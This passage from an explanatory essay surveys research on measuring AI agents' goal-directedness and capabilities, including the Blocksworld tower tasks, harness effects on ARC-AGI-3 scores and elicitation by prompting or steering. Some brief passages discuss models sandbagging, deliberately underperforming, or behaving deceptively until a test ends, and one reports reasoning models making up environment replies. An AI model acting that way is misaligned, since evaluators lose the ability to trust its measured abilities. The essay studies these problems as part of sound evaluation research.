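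$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{near-optimal for a random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{drawn at random})}.$$

A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which only a few states provide, as in chess, where points come only at the end of a game. Such rewards should favour policies that look far ahead. Because these probabilities are hard to calculate directly, Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which of the two sources a policy came from. If the sources are equally common and the classifier gives an 80% probability that a policy came from the first, G is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In 10,000 toy environments, the most useful clue was whether the policy made the agent stay where it was. Optimised policies did this less often.

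They then fine-tuned Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, giving it feedback on one piece of each text, on ten pieces or on all of them. A classifier using the models' internal activity could rank them by how sparse the feedback had been, even for models trained on a different set of problems. So sparse training leaves a trace inside the network, but that is far from showing that the model has a goal. Xu and Rivera did not test whether the sparsely trained models pursued anything more persistently than the others.

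### Three explanations of a lost game

To infer a goal from behaviour, a tester needs a model of how an agent with that goal would act. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much the inference depends on this model. They describe an agent by a reward function R, for what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. Even an observer who knows the agent's entire policy π can only look for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

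Suppose a player loses a game. At every turn it had a choice between moves that would win, draw or lose, and it always chose one that would lose. At least three pairs fit:

| Explanation | What the player wants | How the player chooses |
|---|---|---|
| A skilled player who wants to lose | 1 for a loss, −1 for a win | Picks the move with the highest value |
| A perfectly perverse player who wants to win | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss | Picks the move with the lowest value |
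| A fixed habit with no aim | 0 for everything | Plays these moves whatever the reward |

If the habit covers every position, all three players will make the same moves in every future game, so watching more games won't tell them apart. The first two descriptions fit the engine Worstfish equally well. We can describe it as wanting to lose and playing superbly, or as wanting to win and always getting it wrong, and even reading its code would not settle which description is right.

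Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. The losing player's moves are therefore compatible with wanting to win, to lose or to collect knights.

Most people would dismiss the perverse player as far-fetched, but a preference for simple explanations can't replace that judgement, because it favours explanations that reveal nothing about what the agent is after. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy. The fixed habit is almost that simple, since it consists of the policy and a reward of zero. So is the pair that combines the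 trivial utility function from before, which rewards the agent for doing whatever it does, with a planner that picks the largest immediate reward.

An explanation that people would find reasonable has to specify which choices were mistakes and how bad they were, and this takes extra information. Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove that the extra information is needed, but they support the claim with evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and within one person over time.

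Ruling out the trivial explanations would still leave the perverse player. Negating both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we cannot use simplicity to tell whether the player wants to win or to lose. This result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true planner and reward have a very short name, but they would already have to know the true pair.

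A poker example from the same paper shows that opposite goals can fit the same action even when the agent acts sensibly on its beliefs. Alice has a full house, kings and tens, which only the two remaining tens could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an observer could tell which goal she has by looking at how she decides, because one calculation uses the odds of the cards and the other uses Bob's behaviour. This works only if the observer knows what the parts of her calculation represent.

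### A known goal and unknown beliefs

An agent's beliefs can make its behaviour hard to predict even when the tester knows its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume the agent picks whichever action it believes is best for a goal the tester can observe. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where the tester watched it. They then ask whether the tester can predict what the agent will do in a new setting.

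Their example, with the equations converted into percentages, is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure is good in 40% of patients. Treatment 0 works for 50% of these patients, and treatment 1 works for all of them. Each treatment works for a third of the other patients. Overall, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI prescribes treatment 1.

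Now suppose every patient also takes a second drug, which gives them all good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that both fit the earlier record perfectly. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so an AI that believed this model would switch to treatment 0. We can't tell from the record which model the AI believes, because the record contains no patients whose blood pressure was good only because of a drug. If the AI did switch, an observer might think it had made a mistake or no longer cared about the patients, even though its goal had not changed.

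Bellot and colleagues work out exactly when a tester can rule an action out. In the simplest case, the agent has no information about the individual patient, outcomes Y lie between 0 and 1, and someone fixes a variable at the value z. The tester can rule out action d* if and only if some other action d satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z]\,P_d(z) \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y \mid z]\,P_{d^*}(z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z),$$

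where the subscripts show which action the agent took in the original setting. The left side is the result of d if it fails for everyone who did not already have z, and the right side is the result of d* if it succeeds for all of them. To rule out treatment 0, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the tester can't. With the same success rates, the tester could have ruled it out if more than two thirds of patients had had good blood pressure to begin with. In general, the more common the new condition was in the old record, the better the tester can predict.

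### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and conclude that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively". In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the tester's model of it, not a property that the system has on its own.

Some cases are awkward for MEG. If there is no cheese in the grid, or if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering. These cases are only a weak objection to MEG as its inventors interpret it.

 

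MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent scores 0 for any outcome it cannot affect. They treat the score as a measure of evidence, so a score of 0 does not imply that the agent has no goal. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the score of 0 but object that every behaviour in the empty grid gets the same score. That seems the right result when no behaviour could provide evidence either way.

Their point about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. For almost any goal, a tester can write down a slightly more specific one that fits the same record of behaviour. The tester can put cream cheese in the grid to find out whether the mouse will settle for it, but countless other questions remain. The practical answer is to test the distinctions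 that matter for how people will use the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If one turns away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on how the first mouse reasons, including what it expects the second to do, and the calculations needed grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

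They doubt that looking inside a system would help, because different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier given the raw weights could not identify which task a network had learned. This is limited evidence against Xu and Rivera, because their language-model classifier read internal activity instead of weights. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* takes the opposite view, that knowing a system's structure is probably the only practical way to find out what it will do. A commenter on that post notes that a goal-directed system could adopt almost any behaviour for a while to deceive. The reply is that it must eventually act towards its goal, but this may happen only after the test is over. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening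 on a system to test whether it has a mechanism that stores a goal or only appears to have a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations, where testers can see how persistently the agents behave without first deciding what goal they have. They accept that the existing measures can be useful if testers state their assumptions.

### What a tester can assume and vary

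People routinely judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. In machine learning, a common one is that an agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with random errors. This assumption excludes the perverse player. It works badly when errors follow a pattern, because a beginner who falls into the same trap every game will seem to want to fall into it. With a trained system, the tester may also know what the training rewarded. Rewarding a network for winning seems unlikely to produce a planner that reliably finds the worst move.

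Testers can also choose the situations in which they observe an agent. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why behaviour may not reveal a reward function. First, two reward functions may differ only in ways that never affect a decision, such as counting in cents instead of dollars or adding the same bonus to every state. Second, they may differ in ways that can affect decisions but still lead to the same behaviour in the environment the tester chose. In the second case, a different environment can separate them.

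Suppose an agent values three outcomes at 0, x and 1, and the tester wants to know x. The tester offers a choice between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise. An agent that maximises its average reward takes the gamble when q is greater than x. Each choice can halve the range in which x might lie, so ten choices locate it to within about a thousandth. Amin and Singh prove that a tester who can set up any environment on a given set of states needs only a small (logarithmic) number of experiments to recover the reward function, apart from differences that would not affect the agent's choices in any of those environments.

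Their proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally. An agent with the opposite reward that always chose the worst action by that reward would make the same choices in all of these experiments, so varying the environment cannot replace an assumption about rationality. Experiments also cannot rule out an agent that values everything equally, since such an agent might do anything, including what the tester saw. But given a reasonable assumption about how the agent chooses, testers can use a new situation to distinguish goals that led to the same behaviour in the old one. This is how they detect unintended goals.

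A tester can also report a score for a named goal rather than look for the agent's one true goal. A score such as "This policy scores 0.37 nats for reaching the cheese, in this grid, compared with random movement" depends on the tester's choices, but anyone who makes the same choices will get the same number. The score doesn't show whether a losing player is skilled and wants to lose or is perverse and wants to win. This makes no difference for predicting the next game, since both would play the same moves. It matters to Armstrong and Mindermann because they study machines that infer what people want and then act on it, and a machine that inferred the opposite goal would work against the person it was meant to help. It also matters to anyone who plans to change the agent. Correcting how the perverse player chooses moves would make it a strong player, but the skilled player has no such fault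 to correct.

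## Estimating what an agent is able to do

Maximum entropy goal-directedness can't distinguish a weak player who is trying from a strong one who rarely tries. To tell them apart, a tester has to estimate what each can do. No test shows this directly, because a test records only what an agent did under its conditions.

Failure and success can both mislead about what an agent is able to do. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room Kevin makes mistakes, but he still has the ability. He could also lack the ability yet sort every vase correctly, perhaps because he has seen these vases before and memorised their labels, or because he is sorting them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones.

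### Ability as success when trying

According to Harding and Sharadin, people who work on machine learning mostly assume that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some conditions. These conditions include the wording of the prompt, the method for picking words from the model's probabilities, and any software around the model. This definition allows for a capable model failing under poor conditions, but it also counts a model as capable when it succeeds without having the ability. Suppose someone tells a language model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34. The model would give the right answer every time, but this is no evidence that it can add.

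Harding and Sharadin therefore borrow an idea that philosophers have applied to human abilities since the early twentieth century. Roughly, a model is able to do a task if it would reliably succeed when it tried. More exactly, there must be some set of conditions in which, across many versions of the task, the model's output is reliably a success when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task.

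Measuring goal-directedness requires an estimate of capability first, so if capability itself depends on trying, the reasoning seems circular.

The circularity is weaker than it looks, because Harding and Sharadin mean very little by "trying". Under their test, a model's output counts as an attempt at a task if it changes when the tester changes something that matters to the task and stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should change its answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if "what is 23 + 34?" becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model instructed to answer 57 fails the first part of the test. A model instructed to give a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even if the number happens to be 57.

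The tester excludes outputs that are not attempts, checks how many of the rest are right, and repeats this under several sets of conditions. Say a model refuses 60 questions out of 100 and gets 38 of the other 40 right. Its overall score is 38%, but it succeeds in 95% of its attempts. If those 40 were the easiest questions, the model might do much worse on the 60 it refused. Harding and Sharadin warn against claims about ability when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

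So the tester has to recognise an attempt, but doesn't have to measure how hard the agent is trying. The tester can estimate the agent's ability before measuring how fully the agent uses it.

The two-part test can still pass an agent that isn't attempting the intended task. A model that multiplies whenever it is asked to add would answer 782 to 23 + 34. That answer changes when 23 becomes 24 and stays the same when the wording changes, so the model passes as attempting addition. The sandbagger would also pass, because an expert's moves depend on the position and not on the colour of the board. To catch these cases, the tester has to compare the intended task with rival explanations, as the full definition requires, which involves some judgement about the agent's goal.

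Harding and Sharadin offer the test as only one way to apply their definition, and they admit other limits. In a task like translation, almost any change to the text matters, which leaves little to vary for the second part of the test. Testers also can never tell from behaviour alone which explanation is best, so they may have to look inside the model.

Training a chatbot on human feedback makes it much less likely to attempt hate speech, but Harding and Sharadin think it mostly leaves the ability intact, since clever prompts or a little more training can bring the behaviour back. If such training worked perfectly, no prompt could make the model try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it would be odd to call it able. One fix from the philosophical literature is to call an agent able only if some action actually available to it would lead to success if the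 agent tried it.

### Bringing an ability out

Researchers call the search for favourable conditions elicitation. A simple way to start is to test each skill separately, as Everitt and colleagues did when they asked models only to estimate a block's height. A short question leaves little room for planning errors and is easy to mark. But a model may use a different method to answer the short question than it uses in the full task, and combining skills can be a separate skill that these tests don't measure.

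Improving a prompt takes little effort and leaves the model unchanged. Harding and Sharadin distinguish two ways this helps. Worked examples mainly get the model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step mainly raises its chance of success once it is attempting the task. The best prompt for one model may be a poor one for another, so they argue that a fair comparison of abilities gives each model the conditions that suit it best, as long as the prompt doesn't give the answer away.

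Researchers can also change a model's internal activity while it works. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how this activity changed in a small language model, Qwen3-4B, after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. They converted the difference to fit a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and added it to that model's activity as it answered maths questions. The larger model's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 71.3% without any change to its weights. They call an ability latent if prompting or this kind of steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. In their experiments, the gains were larger when the model already had more of the ability, which suggests that the method mostly brings out existing ability.

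Further training is a good check on prompting because it doesn't depend on finding the right words. But it can also create the ability the tester was looking for, and nobody has a sharp boundary between revealing a skill and teaching it. Harding and Sharadin consider a model with extra training a new model, but they accept light training as indirect evidence about the old one. If a model learns a task with very little computation compared with its original training, it probably had most of the ability already. They suggest that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard an ability is to bring out.

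A genuine success under any of these conditions puts a floor under the estimate. Failure proves less, because no tester can try every prompt.

### Inferring abilities from a pattern of results

Another approach is to keep the conditions the same and vary the tasks. Suppose an agent has to fetch a reward hidden behind one of three walls. If it fails, it may not understand that hidden things still exist, it may have forgotten which wall to look behind, or it may be bad at getting around walls. If it does well at other tasks that need memory or difficult navigation, the most likely explanation is that it doesn't understand that hidden things still exist. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) turns this reasoning into a statistical method.

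The tester first writes down what each task demands, such as how far the agent has to travel, and how demands and abilities combine. Burden and colleagues applied the method to the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents looked for rewards in a simulated arena. Leaving out a term for random noise, their model of an agent's chance of success is roughly

$$P = \sigma(n - d + b) \times \sigma(v - s).$$

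Here n is the agent's navigation ability, d is the difficulty due to the reward's distance and direction, and b is the effect of any preference for turning left or right. The agent's visual ability is v, s is higher for smaller rewards, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the model of test-taking. The two parts multiply because an agent that can't see the reward gains nothing from navigating well.

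A program then infers the most probable values of the agent's abilities, preferences and noise from its successes and failures. If an agent reaches large rewards at any distance but misses small ones nearby, the program will estimate that it has high navigation ability and low visual ability. An advantage of this method is that it works for a single agent. The usual methods in psychology estimate a person's ability relative to a population, so if they were applied to AI systems, a system's estimated ability could change whenever someone added new systems to the comparison.

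Burden and colleagues estimated two abilities for each of 68 competing agents from their results on 69 tasks, without knowing anything about how the agents worked. Some agents in the middle of the ranking were noticeably better at one ability than the other, a difference that would not be visible in a total score. For an agent that succeeded 99% of the time, both estimates were at the top of the scale because the tasks were too easy to reveal its limits.

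The equation has no term for effort. An agent with no interest in the reward would fail almost everywhere, and the method would estimate its abilities as low, as it would for an agent that couldn't see or move. The pattern of failures may still help tell the two apart, because failures from lack of skill should become more common as tasks get harder, while failures from indifference need not. However, the method would treat failures from indifference as noise.

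### Supplying or corrupting the earlier steps

Hu, Potetz and colleagues intervene on the task itself. Their method, in Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, is called causal task decomposition, and they apply it to language models that also take in images and video. They break a task into smaller ones and draw a diagram of which steps depend on which. For any step X, they put all its prerequisites into a chosen state a and measure

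$$\mathrm{Cap}(X; a) = P(X \text{ correct} \mid do(\text{prerequisites of } X = a)),$$

where "do" means that the tester sets the state instead of waiting to see what the model works out. There are three states, and so three measures.

| Measure | What the model receives along with the question |
|---|---|
| Natural capability | Nothing |
| Intrinsic capability | Correct answers to the prerequisites |
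| Resilience capability | Incorrect answers to the prerequisites |

Natural capability is another name for ordinary performance. If intrinsic capability is much higher than natural capability, the model can do the step and was failing because of something earlier. If both are low, the step itself is probably the problem.

Hu and colleagues tested 12 models on 10 tasks with 46 steps in total. Cognitive tasks, which need higher-level reasoning, had the lowest natural capability, at 0.41, but correct prerequisites raised it to 0.72 and removed more than half of the errors. A tester who saw only the 0.41 might have concluded that the models were bad at reasoning. On spatial and temporal tasks, nearly three quarters of the errors remained even with correct prerequisites.

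The results also show that scoring each step separately can mislead. In one six-step task, supplying the answer to a single earlier step raised accuracy on the last step from 0.27 to 0.65, but the model scored lowest on a different step when it attempted each one separately. Across the benchmark, supplying only the most helpful prerequisite gave 84% of the gain from supplying all of them, and that prerequisite was rarely the hardest one for models.

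Incorrect prerequisites made every model worse at perception and spatial tasks, but made 10 of the 12 models better at cognitive tasks. A wrong answer can apparently still help by showing the model what sort of steps to take. Correct answers may help partly for the same reason, in which case intrinsic capability measures more than the final step alone.

Intrinsic capability is also still a measure of what the model did. If a tester gave chess players a correct list of the threats on the board, the beginner would play better, but the sandbagger would keep losing. A tester who judged by wins would rate the sandbagger's intrinsic capability as low.

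### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in one setup and 70.3% in another.

The difference lies in the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, describes its two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a page about the model's predecessor. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

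| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model did far better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard setup with maximum effort. A tester who saw only the right-hand column would think reasoning effort hardly mattered.

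ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the adapter harness to show how well a model does with the memory features its provider designed for it. The choice of harness can change the ranking. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* table, which does not name the harness, lists it at 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2 at 100%.

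If capability is what a model can do at its best, 100% is the better estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra. The adapter only gives the model back its own earlier reasoning and doesn't tell it the rules of any game. Harding and Sharadin would count the harness as a condition of the test, and their definition only requires reliable success under one set of conditions.

One could object that memory is part of the ability and that the adapter's software supplies it. Harding and Sharadin think that the boundary of a model is largely a matter of convention, and that sufficiently complex software around a model creates a new model. Similarly, when ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a setup where the model could write and run code, and the model built tools such as a maze solver, it described the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

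The 70.3% figure measures how well the model plays when it must decide for itself what to write down, and it is the more relevant figure for anyone who will run the model without access to its earlier reasoning. The same model recovered the missing 30 points when the software preserved its reasoning, so neither a lack of skill at the games nor a lack of persistence explains their loss.

### Signs of a bad estimate

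OpenAI had run into this problem before with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8% in the official harness. The Decoder reports that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the score puzzled the company because the model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. Keeping the model's reasoning and compressing old context tripled the score. A result far out of line with a model's other abilities is a reason to recheck the test.

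Performance above the supposed ceiling is stronger evidence that the estimate is wrong. Balasubramanian and colleagues steered the base model of Qwen3-14B to a score of 71.3% in maths, while the post-trained version scored 67.8%, so the post-trained score would have been too low a ceiling for the base model. A ceiling that a tester calculates from separate skills can also be too low if the agent finds a shortcut that avoids one of them.

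An estimate is also suspect if extra resources lower it. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra did worse with low reasoning effort than with none, so the 17.5% must understate what it could do. Scoring errors can also make a model look less capable than it is. Harding and Sharadin mention a coding test on which GPT-4 seemed to get worse after an update, but it had only changed the format of its answers. A model may also underperform on purpose, which is another reason to treat a low score as weaker evidence than a high one.

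Estimates can also be too high, in which case the agent tends to fail when the questions change slightly. The language model BERT did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by relying on crude cues such as how many words the sentences shared. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples in which those cues pointed to the wrong answer.

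## Comparing performance with what the agent's abilities allow

A tester who has estimated what an agent can do still has to work out how much of that ability the agent is using. Everitt and colleagues place the agent's actual return on a scale that runs from the return of random behaviour to the best return possible at the agent's level of ability. Their measure of goal-directedness is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{ceiling}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

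Each R is an average return, and the ceiling is the highest average return that any policy with the agent's ability could achieve. The numerator is how much the agent gained over random behaviour, and the denominator is the most that an agent of its ability could have gained.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, and each block is equally likely to have any height between 5 and 10 cm. A tower of two blocks picked at random would average 15 cm. Someone who knew all the heights exactly would average 17.5 cm. Agents A and B have to measure the blocks, and A is better at it.

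| Agent | Best possible at its ability | What it builds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.2 cm | 16.1 cm | (16.1 − 15) / (17.2 − 15) = 0.5 |
| B | 16.0 cm | 16.0 cm | (16.0 − 15) / (16.0 − 15) = 1 |

Agent A builds the taller tower but gets the lower score, because B does as well as its abilities allow and A gains only half of what it could. A would average 16.1 cm if it chose carefully half the time and blindly the other half, or if it were a little careless every time. Its score would be the same in both cases.

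A score of 0 means the agent does no better than random. An agent that measures the blocks perfectly and then stacks the two shortest would average 12.5 cm and score −1, so the score distinguishes a skilled agent that is trying to lose from one that acts at random. A score above 1 means the tester has underestimated the agent's abilities. If B started building towers of 16.5 cm, its score would be 1.5, and the tester should raise the ceiling.

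The score is least reliable for agents with little ability. If an agent's ceiling is only 15.2 cm, an extra 0.1 cm of tower height raises its score by 0.5. Having fewer blocks causes a similar problem, because with three blocks even perfect knowledge adds only 1.25 cm to the random average.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, an earlier interim report by Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024), made no such correction for ability. It treated goal-directedness as intention plus competence, and focused more on competence because an incompetent agent with bad aims poses less danger. In one of its simulations, a language model haggled with a seller. In another, it ran a business and had to pick the most profitable decisions within a budget. GPT-4o made better business decisions than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which beat random choice. But GPT-3.5 Turbo also made more than five errors per run,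 mostly by going over budget, and was worse at arithmetic, so its lower profits are weak evidence of how hard it was trying. GPT-4o did badly when the most profitable choices were illegal or went against the company's values, probably because of its safety training. The profit score doesn't distinguish GPT-3.5 Turbo's mistakes from GPT-4o's avoidance of such choices, since both lower it. Random choice scored about 0.5, because an agent had to pick the worst options on purpose to score 0. Subtracting the random return, as Everitt and colleagues do, gives random behaviour a score of 0.

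### Calculating the ceiling

Everitt and colleagues test a model's skills separately and use the results to calculate the ceiling on its performance. The tasks are set in Blocksworld, a simple text environment where a model can measure, pick up and stack blocks. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, one reading is typically off by about 0.8 cm, the average of four by 0.4 cm, and the average of sixteen by 0.2 cm. The model is told that readings are noisy, that repeating them helps, and that there is no limit on how many it can take.

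In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. A simulation then works out how tall a tower the model should be able to build:

1. Take the blocks from one of the model's real attempts at the tower task.
2. For each block, draw one of the recorded errors at random and add it to the true height.
3. Stack the two blocks that now look tallest, and record the true height of that tower.
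4. Stack two blocks at random, and record that height too.

If the blocks are 9.5, 9.0, 8.6, 6.9 and 5.4 cm and the errors for the first three are −0.2, −0.5 and +0.3 cm, the third block looks taller than the second, so the simulated agent builds a tower of 18.1 cm instead of 18.5 cm. The real agent is therefore not penalized for mistakes of this size. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting and used the averages in the formula.

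The tower task is one of four, and the others require more skills.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, picking the best |
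| Plan and Execute | Do the same, and also build the towers | The three above, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same, but measure the blocks first | All five |

For Cognitive Effort, the simulation gives the agent as many random arrangements as the model listed when asked for all of them. It adds the model's typical calculation errors, chooses the arrangement that looks best, and misplaces as many blocks as the model usually did when choosing. Five blocks allow only 15 arrangements, so an agent could check them all. In the last two tasks, each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and an excerpt from Wikipedia has a 20% chance of interrupting the game.

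A mistake lowers the ceiling only if the model also makes it in the separate tests. In one attempt at the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Flash estimated three blocks at 6, 8 and 6 cm and decided to put the 8 cm block on one of the others. That makes the lower tower 6 cm high, while stacking the two 6 cm blocks would have made it 8 cm. If the model makes the same mistake when it only has to choose an arrangement, the measure treats the mistake as a lack of ability. Otherwise, the mistake reduces the model's goal-directedness score.

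This method needs a task that divides into parts and a way to calculate the overall result from the results of the parts. Chess has no obvious version of either. A tester can examine a player's tactics and endgames separately, but no simple calculation turns those results into the share of games the player should win.

### The results from 2025

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku), OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo) and Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash). Each model attempted every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks, using 30 random seeds. The researchers also tried models trained to reason at length before answering, but excluded them because they often made up the environment's replies. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight,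 and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the four tasks on models from 2026. Other researchers have continued to work on measuring tendencies. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), for example, builds on the work of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues and supplies test items for more tendencies.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one attempt at the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure each one several times. It then built a poor pair of towers without measuring again.

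An agent can take fewer measurements and still be trying its best, because it only needs to know which blocks are tallest to build the tower. In one run of Information Gathering, the same model measured all four blocks once, then took three more readings of each of the two that looked tallest, and built the best possible tower. The score is based on the tower's height, so skipping unneeded measurements doesn't lower it.

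For the same reason, real carelessness lowers the score only a little. With five blocks, an agent that measures each block once and stacks the two that look tallest will average about 17.2 cm, compared with 17.5 cm for perfect knowledge. A model that could measure very precisely but settles for one reading would still score about 0.9. The forum post *GDM paper* puts Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above 95% and even GPT-4 above 70%, and concludes that the test is mostly saturated. Everitt and colleagues emphasise instead that most of the models fell short on tasks with at most five blocks. Even the two best seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the gaps were too small for the researchers to be sure. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet is already near the top, though, these tasks can't show whether a newer model is more goal-directed.

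In Plan and Execute, the measure separated ability from its use. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built arrangements about as well in the full task as in the separate test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost flawless at building a given arrangement but did no better than the other models in the full task, so they scored lower.

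The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a property of the model and depends only partly on the task. The evidence would be stronger if the tasks had less in common. All four involve stacking blocks, and three share the same tests of listing, calculating and choosing. The researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks from dozens of domains. They also excluded attempts that were unfinished after about 100 steps, most of which came from the smaller models. If some of those models had lost track of the goal, excluding these attempts made their scores too high.

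### Setbacks and encouragement

Psychologists often measure motivation by persistence. In some tests, people have to do more and more work for the same reward. In others, they try to rearrange letters into words, and some sets of letters have no solution. Everitt and colleagues devised a similar test in which a model has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower falls when it reaches a certain height. The model can then stop or start again. In one run, a version of GPT-4 stopped after its tower fell at five blocks, reasoning that the wind might make building impossible. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro started again after its tower fell at 11 blocks, and stacked all 15.

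Ranking the models by the average height they reached gives much the same order as the main scores, except for the Gemini models. The test doesn't correct for ability, though, and its results depend on how a model interprets the information about wind. After each fall, the model receives a message that strong winds are making it very difficult to build. A model that interprets this to mean a second attempt will fail may stop even if its motivation to finish the tower is as strong as that of a model that continues.

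The number of readings a model takes when estimating a single block is another sign of persistence, and ranking the models by it also gave a similar order, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and measured the same block repeatedly, which raises the count without showing persistence, so Everitt and colleagues used the median to reduce the effect of these loops.

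On Information Gathering, adding "Really go for it" to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions improved its towers, and telling it that nothing really matters made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the towers were well below what its measuring ability allowed.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in five models of about the same age, using more than 1,300 tasks and ten prompts. Another language model rated the answers. Prompts that called a task meaningless or hopeless reliably led to shorter answers, less apparent effort and worse performance. Prompts that offered money, threatened punishment or gave encouragement had mixed effects. One discouraging prompt included the words "no point in trying hard", so a model that made less effort may have been following instructions. The encouraging prompts are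 more informative, because a model with ability to spare ought to improve when encouraged. Some models didn't improve, which could mean that they had little ability to spare or that a sentence of encouragement wasn't enough to bring it out.

Nahum and colleagues suggest that insufficient effort may explain some of the apparent limits of language models. They did not estimate what each model could have done, so their results can't show how often this happens. They also asked the models to rate their own motivation. Ratings of interest, challenge and value formed one group, which the researchers call "want", and ratings of mastery and fear formed another, "able". The two groups had a correlation of 0.66, so wanting to do a task and being able to do it were far from separate even in the models' own reports.

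### When a model can do every step but not the whole

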